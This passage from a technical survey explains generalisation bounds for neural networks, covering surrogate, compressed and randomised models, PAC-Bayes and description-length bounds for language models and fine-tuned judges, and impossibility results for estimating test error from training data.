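In linear regression with noisy labels, the minimum-norm interpolator can be nearly optimal even though two-sided bounds over fixed sets stay large. Negrea and colleagues use the minimum-norm interpolator of the same inputs with noise-free labels as the surrogate. Nobody could train this model, because the noise-free labels are unknown, but they can still use it in a proof. Its weights are the projection of the true weight vector onto the span of the training inputs, so they are never longer than the true weights. The trained model's weights have no such limit, because fitting the noise makes them longer.

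In the earlier junk-features example, with 10,000 training points and a noise variance of 1, the gap divides roughly as follows on average.

| Part of the gap | Size | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in test error | 0.001 | A direct calculation of how fitted noise affects new predictions |
| Surrogate's own gap | 0.0001 | Uniform convergence over all possible surrogates |
| Difference in training error | 1 | The average squared label noise |

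The uniform convergence bound on the surrogate's gap is about 0.11 here, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The bound is far above the true value, but it goes to zero as the sample grows, under the conditions that Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler found for benign overfitting. Negrea and colleagues first claimed this result under slightly weaker conditions, then corrected it after Alexander Tsigler pointed out an error.

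Uniform convergence therefore explains why a model trained on clean labels would generalise, but not why fitting the noise does so little harm. To explain that, Negrea and colleagues use the direct analysis by Bartlett and his co-authors.

### A classifier that forgets some input bits

Their other example has no label noise. Each input is a random string of $2d$ bits, labelled by whether at most half of the bits are 1. The learner returns a classifier that is wrong only on the complements of training inputs (the same strings with every bit flipped), except for complements that are also in the training sample. Its test error is at most $n2^{-2d}$. As with the mirror-image learner, flipping every training input gives an equally likely sample, and the classifier almost always misclassifies all of it.

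To build the surrogate, we erase the first $k$ bits of every training input, fill them in at random and apply the learner to the result. The resulting randomised classifier has the same average test error as the original. Its error on the flipped sample is about $2^{-k}$, down from 1, because the random bits rarely match the erased ones. The surrogate can make errors on the training set, but its average training error is at most $(n-1)2^{-2d}$.

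The resulting bound on the average gap of the original classifier is

$$(n-1)2^{-2d}+2\sqrt{\ln 2}\,\sqrt{n\,\big((2d-k)n+1\big)}\;2^{-k}.$$

With 1,000 examples of 100 bits each, forgetting 10 bits per example gives a vacuous bound of about 15, forgetting 20 gives 0.014, and forgetting 30 gives about 0.00001. Here nearly all of the bound comes from uniform convergence of the surrogate. But the argument needs an exact description of the learner and the input distribution, and nobody knows which information to erase for a network trained on photographs.

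### Networks with short descriptions

For real networks, researchers add noise to the weights or compress them to get a surrogate that they can train or compute. Dziugaite and Roy used noise in 2017. They searched for the distribution over weights that minimised a PAC-Bayes bound, and obtained a non-vacuous bound for a randomised three-layer network on MNIST.

The second route charges a network for the number of bits needed to describe it. Before seeing the data, we fix a code that assigns bit strings to networks, such that no string is the beginning of another. We then give a network with a $C$-bit string the failure probability $\delta 2^{-C}$. These probabilities add up to at most $\delta$, so by the union bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every network in the code satisfies

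$$L_{\mathcal D}(h)\le\hat L_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{C\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is the finite-class bound with the failure probability divided unequally among the models, so it is a form of uniform convergence over a fixed set. With 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, it guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 only if the model's description takes no more than about 1,700 bits, the size of 54 ordinary 32-bit parameters.

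Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, describe how researchers learned to meet such budgets. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues (2018) measured how well each layer tolerates perturbations and related this to the length of the network's description. Wenda Zhou and colleagues (2019) used the code length of a network after reducing the number of parameters or rounding the weights (quantisation). Sanae Lotfi and colleagues (2022) trained only a short vector, which a fixed random matrix turns into a change to all the weights. The matrix and the starting weights come from a random seed, so the code needs little more than the quantised vector.

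Bazinet and colleagues also built surrogates of both kinds, using a convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. The resulting bounds hold with 99% confidence and show how close this approach can now get to the measured error.

| Surrogate | Dataset | Measured test error | Bound on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised weights | MNIST | 0.82% | 2.28% |
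| Randomised weights | CIFAR-10 | 11.33% | 14.04% |
| Compressed, about 40 bytes | MNIST | 0.89% | 2.45% |
| Compressed, about 30 bytes | CIFAR-10 | 14.95% | 20.15% |

### Priors trained on part of the data

The 30-byte figure counts only the change to a network that Bazinet and colleagues had already trained on half of the CIFAR-10 training set. They computed the bound on the other half. This is valid because a prior, or a code, must be independent only of the examples used to compute the bound. The pretrained network depends only on the first half, so it counts as fixed in advance.

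With pretraining, training after the split needs to change the network only slightly, which keeps the complexity term small, but the pretraining examples no longer count towards $n$. For the randomised ResNet18, Bazinet and colleagues used 60% or 70% of the training set for pretraining.

In that experiment, the relative entropy between the prior and the trained distribution was only 1.62. With about 12,000 examples left, the PAC-Bayes penalty is about 2 percentage points, and it would be almost as large if the relative entropy were zero. Nearly all of the penalty therefore comes from estimating an error from 12,000 examples, as it would with a test set. The result for the compressed network was similar. Even after an extensive search over settings, the best bound on CIFAR-10 came from an update so small that it improved the pretrained network little or not at all.

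These bounds are valid, but they mostly certify what the network learned during pretraining, which adds nothing to their complexity term. Measuring how much complexity ordinary training adds requires a prior chosen without using any of the data.

### Pretrained language models

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits, so a bound above that is vacuous.

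Tokens in a document depend on one another, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to them. To get around this, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) treated each document as one independent example in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. The loss also has no upper limit, because a model can give the actual token a probability close to zero. Their bound is therefore for a smoothed model that mixes the original predictions with a small share of uniform guessing.

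There are far fewer documents than tokens, so the compression had to be extreme. SubLoRA combines the random-subspace training of 2022 with LoRA, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices. It gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, including some with over 800 million parameters. But the compressed model with the best bound produced ungrammatical text.

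Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count tokens instead. They consider the difference between the model's expected loss on each token, given the preceding text, and its actual loss. Given that text, the difference averages zero, even though the tokens depend on one another. Running sums of these differences form a martingale, and Azuma's inequality bounds them much as Hoeffding's inequality bounds sums of independent terms.

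Because the bound divides by the number of tokens, which is in the billions or more, quantising an ordinary pretrained model was enough to make the bound non-vacuous. The table gives bounds for GPT-2 on OpenWebText (9 billion tokens) and for LLaMA2 on the Amber dataset (1.2 trillion tokens). The LLaMA2 models use two bits per weight.

| Quantised model | Parameters | Bound, bits per token | Uniform guessing | Bound on the share of wrong top predictions |
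|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.82% |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 | 89.50% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.50% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 70 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.26% |

The larger models fit the data better but have looser bounds. At two bits per weight, the description of LLaMA2-70B adds roughly 20 percentage points to the bound in the last column, compared with about 6 for LLaMA2-7B. Subtracting these amounts from the bounds gives a training error of about 38% for the larger model and 41% for the smaller one.

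The bound limits the expected loss when the next token is redrawn after a context from the sample. Unlike ordinary test error, it doesn't cover new contexts. The 2024 paper defends this quantity on the grounds that many contexts allow many continuations, so a model can't do well just by repeating the token it saw. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of the quantity also had a 97.9% correlation with average accuracy on other tasks. The best bound for a Markov chain, which predicts from the last few tokens by counting, is about 10.5 bits. The bound for GPT-2 small is well below that.

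Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound with an inequality that accounts for how much the loss varies. Let $\mathcal C$ be the length of the model's description in bits, multiplied by $\ln 2$ and divided by the number of training tokens. The main term was proportional to $\sqrt{\mathcal C}$ in the 2024 bound and is proportional to $\mathcal C$ in the new one. This is an improvement because $\mathcal C$ is well below 1.

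They consider models with one parameter for every 20 training tokens, a ratio close to the most efficient use of computing power. At three bits per parameter, $\mathcal C$ is about 0.1, and their formula limits the gap to about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The main term of the older bound alone is about 2.5 nats. A typical training loss is 2 nats and uniform guessing gives a loss of 11, so the guarantee is informative, but the gap it allows is nearly as large as the training loss.

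They evaluated the bound on 4-bit versions of the Pythia models, which have published training data and range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They left out the 12-billion-parameter model because it failed to quantise properly. The bound improved with scale, but its largest term stayed the same because the number of bits per training token was fixed. To argue that this term should shrink too, they estimated how much information a model absorbs from its data by subtracting the final model's loss on the training tokens from the total loss on those tokens during training. This estimate grew only as the square root of the number of parameters. At the sizes they tested, it gives looser bounds than counting quantised weights, but they expect it to give tighter ones somewhere above 20 billion parameters.

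*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its bound on a dictionary of up to 24,576 entries instead of a count of parameters. With 200,000 calibration samples, the bound is 14.84 bits for GPT-2 small and 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B, where guessing gives a loss of 17.97 bits. The measured losses were 7.37 and 6.43 bits, so both bounds are only just informative.

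### Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, so the code only needs to describe the update. The guarantee then covers performance on a task, with prompts as the independent examples.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, by rewarding answers that a program could check. The model samples its answers at random from a distribution that depends on its parameters. Zhu and colleagues express this sampling as adding random noise to every candidate token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. The right kind of noise leaves the distribution of answers unchanged. Once the noise is fixed, the answer is a function of the prompt and the model. The score of a whole answer then counts as one observation, so dependence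 between its tokens doesn't matter.

They first trained a teacher with an ordinary LoRA update, for which the bound would be vacuous. They then trained a student with very few trainable parameters to imitate the teacher, and quantised the student's update to five levels. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy, and its update was on average 14,796 times more compressible. On mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with about 439,000 to 2.5 million prompts, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy and exceeded the accuracy of the model before fine-tuning by 9–51%.

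In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) bound the errors of models that judge whether another model's answer is safe. Their five judges have 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, and they treat prompt-response pairs as independent of one another. They reduce each layer's update to a few numbers and round the numbers for all layers using one shared scale. For an 8-billion-parameter judge with 32 layers, the smallest update takes 80 bits, compared with 576 when each layer has its own scale.

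On BeaverTails, a dataset with about 300,000 examples, the bounds for the five judges were between 16.9% and 22.6%. An 80-bit update adds about one percentage point at that sample size, so nearly all of the bound is the judge's measured error. Ordinary LoRA took 0.8 million to 28 million bits to describe and had a bound of 100%, although its test error was 2.1 to 6.7 points lower. Some bounds were non-vacuous even with 792 examples.

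Both fine-tuning results use the pretrained model as part of the prior, so that model must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound. The datasets are largely public, and some are older than the models. If pretraining included some of the examples with their answers, the theorems would not apply.

The same approach works for prompts, because a prompt is also a short description of a change in behaviour. A uniform prior over prompts gives weak bounds for small samples because there are so many possible prompts. Under this prior, a 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a description length of about 216 nats, which gives a penalty of about 0.47 with 500 examples. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses more informative priors to get non-vacuous bounds from little data.

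### From the surrogate back to the original network

All these theorems apply to the randomised, compressed or distilled model. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, object that the guarantees may not hold for the original network. Drawing a single network from the PAC-Bayes posterior doesn't solve this, because that network still has noise in its weights. Viallard and colleagues point out that the complexity term can also vary a great deal between draws.

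These bounds do not cover one term of the three-part equation, the difference in test error between the original and simplified models. Finzi and colleagues' bound, for instance, starts from the original model's training loss and adds the measured loss from quantisation, so it covers the difference in training error. But it still bounds the expected loss of the quantised and smoothed model, not that of the original.

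For classifiers, Bazinet and colleagues bound the original network's test error using the surrogate's. If the original is wrong on an example and the surrogate is right, the two must give different answers. The original's test error is therefore at most the surrogate's test error plus the probability that they disagree. We can estimate that probability from new unlabelled examples. The table compares the resulting bounds on the original networks with bounds from two methods that need no surrogate. One surrogate in the table is a network trained on a random subset of the training data. Its own bound comes from the remaining examples, which serve as a test set.

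| Method | MNIST (measured error 0.50%) | CIFAR-10 (measured error 5.84%) |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Compressed surrogate | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Randomised surrogate | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Than and Phan's bound, which partitions the input space | 86.55% | 90.58% |
| Norm bound | $3.1\times10^{8}$% | $3.8\times10^{21}$% |

The surrogates give by far the best results, but the CIFAR-10 bounds are three to six times the measured error. For the compressed surrogate, about 20 points come from the bound on its own error and 15 from its disagreement with the original network. The original network must be right in most of these disagreements, since its test error is 9 points lower than the surrogate's, but without labels the method has to count every disagreement as a possible mistake. Bazinet and colleagues measured disagreement on about 9,000 images.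 With labels for those images, an ordinary test-set bound on the original network would be about 6.4%.

The disagreement method can also compare two networks when neither has a useful bound of its own. On Amazon reviews labelled positive or negative, the best 4-bit versions of GPT-2 and DistilBERT, a smaller language model, disagreed with the originals on at most about 2% of reviews, according to the bounds. Quantising every weight to two bits caused a large loss in performance. The 4-bit results suggest that a bound on a quantised model can be informative about the original, but a choice between two labels is much easier to preserve than a distribution over 50,000 tokens.

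Bazinet and colleagues' disagreement bound for unlabelled examples is typically vacuous for losses such as next-token loss, so they use labelled examples instead. Text needs no separate labelling, because the next token is the label, so anyone with new text for measuring disagreement could measure the original model's loss on it directly.

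## Limits on what training data can reveal about test error

Nearly all the bounds so far use only the training sample, the trained model, the architecture and the training algorithm, and each is loose for its own reasons. In 2020, Yiding Jiang and colleagues compared more than a dozen proposed formulas and found none that was reliably close to the true test error. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2024) proves that no formula can be reliably close for overparameterised models without assumptions about the data or the algorithm.

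### A tight bound is an estimator

Suppose a formula turns the sample and the trained model into a number $b$, and that for every distribution and every algorithm, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$b-\varepsilon \le L_{\mathcal D}(h_S)\le b.$$

If $b$ is an upper bound on the test error and is never more than $\varepsilon$ too high, it is also an estimate of the test error with accuracy $\varepsilon$. Conversely, adding $\varepsilon$ to any estimate with accuracy $\varepsilon$ gives an upper bound that is at most $2\varepsilon$ too high. A tight bound therefore exists exactly when an accurate estimator exists, up to a factor of two in $\varepsilon$. An algorithm is estimable if some function of the training sample estimates its test error accurately, with high probability, for every distribution under consideration.

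The estimator can be any function, however long it takes to compute. An impossibility proof for estimators therefore covers every proof technique, including those not yet invented. The only restriction is that the estimator uses no data beyond the training set, so the impossibility does not apply when a test set is available.

Estimating test error is easy if we know the distribution. In the linear Nagarajan–Kolter example, where two-sided uniform convergence fails, an estimator that always returns 0.004% is almost exactly right. Estimation is difficult when one estimator has to work for many distributions. Gastpar and colleagues consider only distributions whose labels some model in the class predicts perfectly. An estimator that fails on these also fails on any collection that includes them.

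### Estimators that see only the sample and the model

Take 1,000 images and a class of models that can label them in all $2^{1000}$ possible ways. Somebody chooses the true labels at random, and we draw 500 training examples from the images. Consider two learners:

- A lucky learner has a favourite labelling, which it returns whenever it fits the training sample. By chance, this is the true labelling, so the test error is 0.
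- An unbiased learner returns a random labelling from all those that fit the sample. At least 500 images are missing from the sample, and it gets about half of those wrong, so its test error is about 25% or more.

In both cases, the estimator receives a training sample and a labelling that agrees with the sample and is otherwise random. These pairs have the same distribution in both cases, so the estimator cannot distinguish the cases. Always answering 12.5% is wrong by at least about 12.5 percentage points for both learners, and any other answer is worse for one of them.

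The general theorem states that, for every class with VC dimension $d$ and every sample of $n \le d/2$ examples, any estimator of test error is wrong by at least $(d-n)/(4d)$, up to a term that vanishes as $d$ grows. This fraction is at least 1/8. The estimator fails in either at least half of the cases with a lucky learner or nearly half of those with an unbiased one. For 60,000 training examples, the theorem needs a VC dimension of at least 120,000. A two-layer network with about 242,000 weights is enough for small colour images, by the construction that Zhang and colleagues used to fit arbitrary labels.

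Gastpar and colleagues argue that the theorem applies to VC bounds, Rademacher bounds, norm and margin bounds, PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior, and measures of how flat the training loss is around the trained weights. Their example is a margin bound for linear classifiers. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, and the learner favours the true classifier and returns it, so the generalisation gap is 0. But many inputs lie very close to the boundary. With 1,000 examples in 10,000 dimensions, the smallest distance from an example to the boundary is typically about 0.00001, and the bound is vacuous for every choice of the margin $\gamma$.

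The theorem assumes that the estimator has no information about the learner, but such information can help a great deal. For example, if we knew that the learner's default labelling was fixed in advance, 500 correct answers would show with 95% confidence that its test error is below 0.6%.

### Estimators that also know the algorithm

Even with complete knowledge of the algorithm, training data do not always reveal test error, as a small example with parity rules shows. A parity rule selects some positions in a string of bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1. There are eight such rules for strings of three bits, including the one that selects no positions.

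Suppose a learner prefers the four rules that ignore the first bit, and returns one of them whenever one fits the sample. We train it on the strings 110 and 011, both with the label 1. Two of the eight rules fit:

| Rule | Output on 110 | Output on 011 | Test error of the returned model if this rule is the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second bit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Parity of the first and third bits | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

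The learner returns the second bit whichever rule is true. The returned model's test error is 0 if the second bit is the true rule and 1/2 if the other rule is, because the two rules disagree on 001, 010, 100 and 111, half of all strings. An estimator that has the learner's code still gets the same sample and the same returned model in both cases. If the two rules are equally likely to be true, its best estimate of the test error is 1/4, which is off by 1/4 in either case.

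Some samples avoid this problem. If the sample contains the string 100, that string's label shows whether the first bit matters. With two random strings of three bits, a tie between two rules, like the one above, happens 37.5% of the time.

Gastpar and colleagues prove that this persists for strings of any length $d$ and samples of at most $d-1$ examples. Their theorem covers every learner that fits the data and prefers a subset of the parity rules in this way. For each such learner, any estimator of its test error is wrong by at least 1/4 with probability at least 14% on some parity task. If the learner is deterministic and the sample has between 6 and $d$ examples, that probability is at least 32%.

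Estimators do worse when the same construction has more labels. The inputs are now lists of numbers from 0 to 10, and a rule multiplies each number by a coefficient, adds the results and takes the remainder after division by 11. Two different rules disagree on 10/11 of all inputs, so the test error of the returned model is either 0 or about 0.91. About ten times in eleven, the sample doesn't show whether the true rule is one that the learner prefers. Any estimator is therefore wrong by at least 0.45 with probability above 40%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin between 0 and 0.91.

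The theorem behind these examples has three conditions. The learner must have a test error of at most $\epsilon$ on some group of tasks, except with small probability. No learner can reliably get its error below $\alpha$ on a larger collection that includes this group. Samples from the group must often look the same as samples from the rest of the collection. Any estimator is then wrong by at least $(\alpha-\epsilon)/2$ with a probability that depends on how often the samples look alike. For parity rules, $\alpha=1/2$ and $\epsilon=0$, so the estimator is wrong by at least 1/4. The general theorem gives a probability of only 2.5% for parity, so Gastpar and colleagues used a separate argument to get 14%.

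They describe this as a trade-off between learning well and being estimable. A learner that always returns the same rule is estimable, because its training error is a good estimate of its test error, but it learns only one task. Some poor learners are not estimable either. For example, reversing all the predictions of a good parity learner gives a bad learner whose test error is just as hard to estimate.

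The parity tasks are artificial, but neural networks can express parity rules. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that SGD can learn suitable subsets of these rules with some specially designed architectures. This makes the theorem relevant to some networks, but it does not show that the networks people use for photographs or text have the required preference.

### Unstable preferences and stable algorithms

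Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, extend the lower bound beyond parity rules. They consider a set $F$ of two-class models and any learner that returns a member of $F$ whenever one fits the sample. They judge the estimator by its average performance over a collection of distributions, which is less demanding than requiring it to work for every distribution.

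Suppose $F$ contains about $2^n$ models, any two of which disagree on about half of the inputs. A model unrelated to the true labels fits all $n$ training examples with probability $2^{-n}$, so on average about one wrong model in $F$ fits by chance. The learner then often has to choose between the true model and one with a test error of about 1/2. Every estimator of test error is wrong by about 1/4 or more with probability at least 16%.

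Gastpar and colleagues also show that every class with a large enough VC dimension $d$ contains a set $F$ for which every estimator is wrong by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6. But this theorem requires the sample size $n$ to be at most $\sqrt d/10$, so $d$ must be at least 100 million for 1,000 examples and at least 360 billion for 60,000. The theorem for estimators that don't know the algorithm needs only $d\ge 2n$. They leave open what happens when $n$ is between order $\sqrt d$ and order $d$.

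The same paper proves a positive result for stable algorithms, which here means algorithms whose test error barely changes when we remove a block of training examples. The estimator sets aside a block, trains the algorithm on the remaining examples and measures the error on the block. Suppose we have 60,000 examples and set aside 10,000. With 95% confidence, the measured error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the test error of the model trained on the other 50,000. If removing the block changes the test error by at most 0.5 points, the measured error is also within about 1.9 points of the test error of the model trained on all 60,000.

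Parity learners fail this condition. Removing one example can change which rule they return, and the test error then jumps from 0 to 1/2.

Gastpar and colleagues also relate the existence of tight bounds to the conditional variance of the algorithm's test error given the sample. Several distributions may still be possible after we have seen the sample, and the model's test error may differ between them. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is the mean of these test errors, and its average squared error is their variance. In the parity example, the test error is 0 or 1/2 with equal probability, so the variance is 1/16 and the estimate's typical error is the square root of that, 1/4.

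### Test error as the probability of an event that depends on the sample

Statisticians have studied a closely related problem since the 1950s. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds and sees 60 species exactly once each. The probability that the next bird belongs to an unrecorded species is called the missing mass. The share of recorded birds that belong to unrecorded species is zero by definition, so it is useless as an estimate. The Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953, divides the number of species seen once by the number of birds recorded, which gives 6%.

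Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, treat both the missing mass and the test error as the probability that a new example falls in a set determined by the sample. The set contains every possible example that the sample leaves out in the case of the missing mass, and every example that the trained model gets wrong in the case of the test error. Conversely, any rule that turns samples into sets corresponds to some learner whose errors are exactly the examples in the set.

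The training error is one estimator for this problem. Another is the leave-one-out estimator, which removes each example in turn, recomputes the set from the others and checks whether the removed example falls in it. For the missing mass this is exactly the Good–Turing estimator, because a bird's species is missing from the rest of the list only if the birdwatcher saw it once. Feldman and colleagues show that the average squared error of the leave-one-out estimator is at most

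$$\frac{1}{2n}+3\gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is the average probability of the part of the set that changes when we remove one example. For the missing mass, $\gamma$ is at most $1/n$, so with 10,000 examples the typical error is at most about 1.9 percentage points.

Their simplest impossibility result concerns choosing the best of many features. Each example is a list of $2^n+1$ bits. One position always contains 1, and all the others are fair coin tosses. After seeing $n$ examples, we select the position with the most ones, taking the earliest if there is a tie, and try to estimate how often it contains 1. With ten examples, there are 1,025 positions, and the probability that exactly one coin-toss position shows ten ones is about 37%. When this happens, two positions have identical records, and each is equally likely to be the one that always contains 1. The true frequency of the selected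 position is therefore 1 or 1/2 with equal probability, and no estimator can reliably determine which from the examples.

This construction needs an enormous number of possible examples. Feldman and colleagues give two others that need far fewer:

| Construction | Number of possible examples | Typical error of any estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the best position | $2^{2^n+1}$ | at least 1/8 |
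| Parity rules | $2^{n+2}$ | at least 1/6 |
| A random collection of about $2^n$ sets | $2n^2$ | at least 1/24 |

For $n = 60{,}000$ training examples, $2n^2$ is 7.2 billion. If there are far fewer possible examples than training examples, the training error is always a good estimate of the test error. Nobody knows whether estimating test error from the training data can be impossible when the number of possible examples is between these two limits.

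### Models that memorise exceptions

Combining the two estimators gives a positive result for a kind of model that ordinary generalisation bounds cannot handle. Suppose a simple base classifier learns a general rule from the sample, and a lookup table then overrides it on every training example. The combined model always has zero training error. It misclassifies a new example only if the example is not in the table and the base classifier gets it wrong.

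To estimate the probability of such a mistake, Feldman and colleagues take the base classifier's training error and subtract the share of training examples that it gets wrong and that occur at least twice. Each of these examples would still be in the table if we removed one copy, so their share estimates how often the table will correct a mistake on new data. The difference is the share of training examples that the base classifier gets wrong and that occur exactly once, which is the Good–Turing estimator restricted to the base classifier's errors.

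Suppose a help desk trains on 10,000 questions. The base classifier gets 800 wrong, and 500 of these repeat another question in the sample. The other 300 occur only once, so the estimated test error is 3%. This estimate requires training the base classifier only once, whereas the leave-one-out estimator would need 10,000 training runs and has no guarantee if the base classifier is unstable.

The restricted estimator has an average squared error of order

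$$\frac{d\ln(en/d)}{n}$$

if the base classifier comes from a class with VC dimension $d$. The result holds for any labels, including labels that no model in the class can fit. With $d=10$ and 100,000 examples, the typical error is about 3 percentage points, before constants. A second bound is of order $(I+1)/n$, where $I$ is the mutual information between the sample and the set of examples that the base classifier gets wrong.

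An accurate training error for the base classifier is not enough to estimate the combined model's test error. Feldman and colleagues construct a base classifier that is wrong on exactly the examples that occur once in the sample, provided the sample passes a certain check. If there are $n$ equally likely examples, these make up about 37% of the sample. The lookup table corrects all of them, so the combined model makes no mistakes, but the estimator gives an error of 37%.

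The result is most useful when examples repeat. If no two training examples are the same, as with photographs, the estimator equals the base classifier's training error. The result also requires a separate base classifier with a VC dimension well below the sample size. Large networks memorise unusual examples too, but they typically don't store them in a separate table, and their VC dimension is usually far above the sample size. Feldman and colleagues leave open the case where memorising an exception also corrects the model on similar inputs.

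### Assumptions about the distribution

These theorems allow bounds that are valid for every distribution but tight only for some, such as the description-length bound. In the earlier example with 1,000 images and 500 training examples, if a model makes no training errors and its labelling has a 50-bit description in a code fixed in advance, its test error is at most about 7.5% with 95% confidence. The bound is vacuous for a labelling that takes 1,000 bits to describe, as nearly all of them do. Fewer than $2^{51}$ of the $2^{1000}$ labellings have a description of 50 bits or less, so they have almost no effect on the average over all labellings in the impossibility theorem.

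The bound is therefore informative only if the true labels follow a rule that is short in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the distribution. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that theorists state such assumptions openly, either by naming the distributions for which a bound is tight or by assuming the algorithm has a property that prevents it from learning the kinds of tasks that cause the trade-off.

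They apply this to Dziugaite and Roy's non-vacuous bound on MNIST, which came without stated assumptions about the data. They think the bound relies on an implicit assumption, for example that SGD usually finds a flat minimum close to the starting weights on this kind of data. They point out that this is not obviously true, and that other tasks would need other priors. The bounds for interpolators in linear regression have an explicit assumption, as recommended, that the inputs are Gaussian, and this allows them to come close to the true error.

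Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge a dispute over how much the theorems matter for existing bounds. One objection is that their definition of an overparameterised setting may not fit the cases people care about. The definition requires that no algorithm can learn every distribution in some collection, and the collection in the proof contains every possible labelling of the inputs, whereas real images and their labels are far from random. Another objection is that a bound can be useful without being tight everywhere, because anyone can compute it for a trained model and compare it with the error on a test set.

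## Whether a bound explains generalisation

A test set gives a tighter guarantee than any bound that uses only the training data. The MNIST network made 50 mistakes on 10,000 test images, a measured error of 0.50%. If its true error were 0.69%, it would make 50 or fewer mistakes on only about 1% of such test sets, so we can say with 99% confidence that its error is below 0.69%. The best surrogate bound for the same network was 1.79%.

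We can also use held-out data to choose between models. Suppose we train 1,000 networks and pick the one with the lowest error on 10,000 validation examples. The networks do not depend on those examples, so the finite-class bound applies. With 95% confidence, the chosen network's validation error is within 2.3 percentage points of its test error. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio, 2017) derives tight guarantees for deep networks from validation sets. It gives generalisation theory three practical roles, which are guaranteeing a low test error, guaranteeing a small generalisation gap, and guiding the choice of model. Held-out data can help with all three, but it leaves fewer labelled examples for training.

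Nagarajan gives three reasons for wanting a bound: to explain why a network generalises, to predict how well it will do, and to improve the training algorithm. Nagarajan suggests that a bound meant as an explanation should use no more information than the training algorithm had, which rules out held-out examples. A prediction can benefit from extra information. For example, Nagarajan found that the share of unlabelled images on which two separately trained networks disagree is close to their test error, which gives a precise estimate without any measure of complexity.

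### What an explanation should predict

A test set measures one network on one distribution, and we have to repeat the measurement if either changes. A VC bound covers every distribution and every training algorithm, but it is far too loose for large networks. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) argue that a satisfactory theory must lie between these extremes, giving up some precision to depend on fewer details.

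Nagarajan and Kolter set out five criteria for such a theory, and Valle-Pérez and Louis set out seven. The lists overlap:

| What the bound should do | Nagarajan and Kolter | Valle-Pérez and Louis |
|---|---|---|
| Be small enough to be informative | Yes | Yes |
| Fall with more training data as the true error does | Yes | Yes |
| Rise when the labels get noisier | Yes | Yes, and also for harder datasets |
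| Follow the effect of the architecture | Width and depth | Also differences such as pooling |
| Follow the effect of the optimiser and its settings | Not listed | Yes |
| Apply to the network that SGD returns, without changes | Yes | Not listed |
| Be quick to compute | Not listed | Yes |
| Come with a theorem whose assumptions hold | Not listed | Yes |

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) argues that a single explanation must cover both why a network generalises on real data and why the same training procedure can memorise random labels.

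No bound that Nagarajan and Kolter knew of in 2019 met all five of their criteria. Valle-Pérez and Louis proposed one that they believe meets four of their seven. It uses the probability $P$ that a network with random weights fits the whole training sample. Suppose we keep drawing random networks until one fits. The relative entropy between the resulting distribution and the original one is $\ln(1/P)$. The training error is zero, so the PAC-Bayes inequality in its simplest form limits the average test error to

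$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{\ln(1/P)+\ln(2n/\delta)}{n-1}\right).$$

With 10,000 examples, 95% confidence and $P=e^{-3000}$, the bound is 26%. For random two-class labels, $P$ is typically no more than about $2^{-n}$, and the bound rises to about 50%, the error of guessing. The bound therefore differs between real and random labels without depending on the number of parameters. However, it applies to a randomly drawn network, so it cannot show how the choice of optimiser affects the error. Valle-Pérez and Louis consider their results on computational efficiency and rigour promising but not conclusive.

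### Ranking thousands of networks

Even a numerically vacuous bound could be useful if it is larger for networks that generalise worse. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this for more than 40 quantities, some from bounds and some from earlier experiments. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks. The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and three values for each of seven hyperparameters (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width), giving $3^7=2{,}187$ combinations. They stopped training when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01 so that differences in training loss would not help predict the generalisation gap.

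Each quantity received two scores, Kendall's $\tau$ and a granulated version on which a high score is harder to get by chance. A quantity that tracked a network's depth but was otherwise random would score 0.36 on ordinary $\tau$ and only 0.11 on the granulated version.

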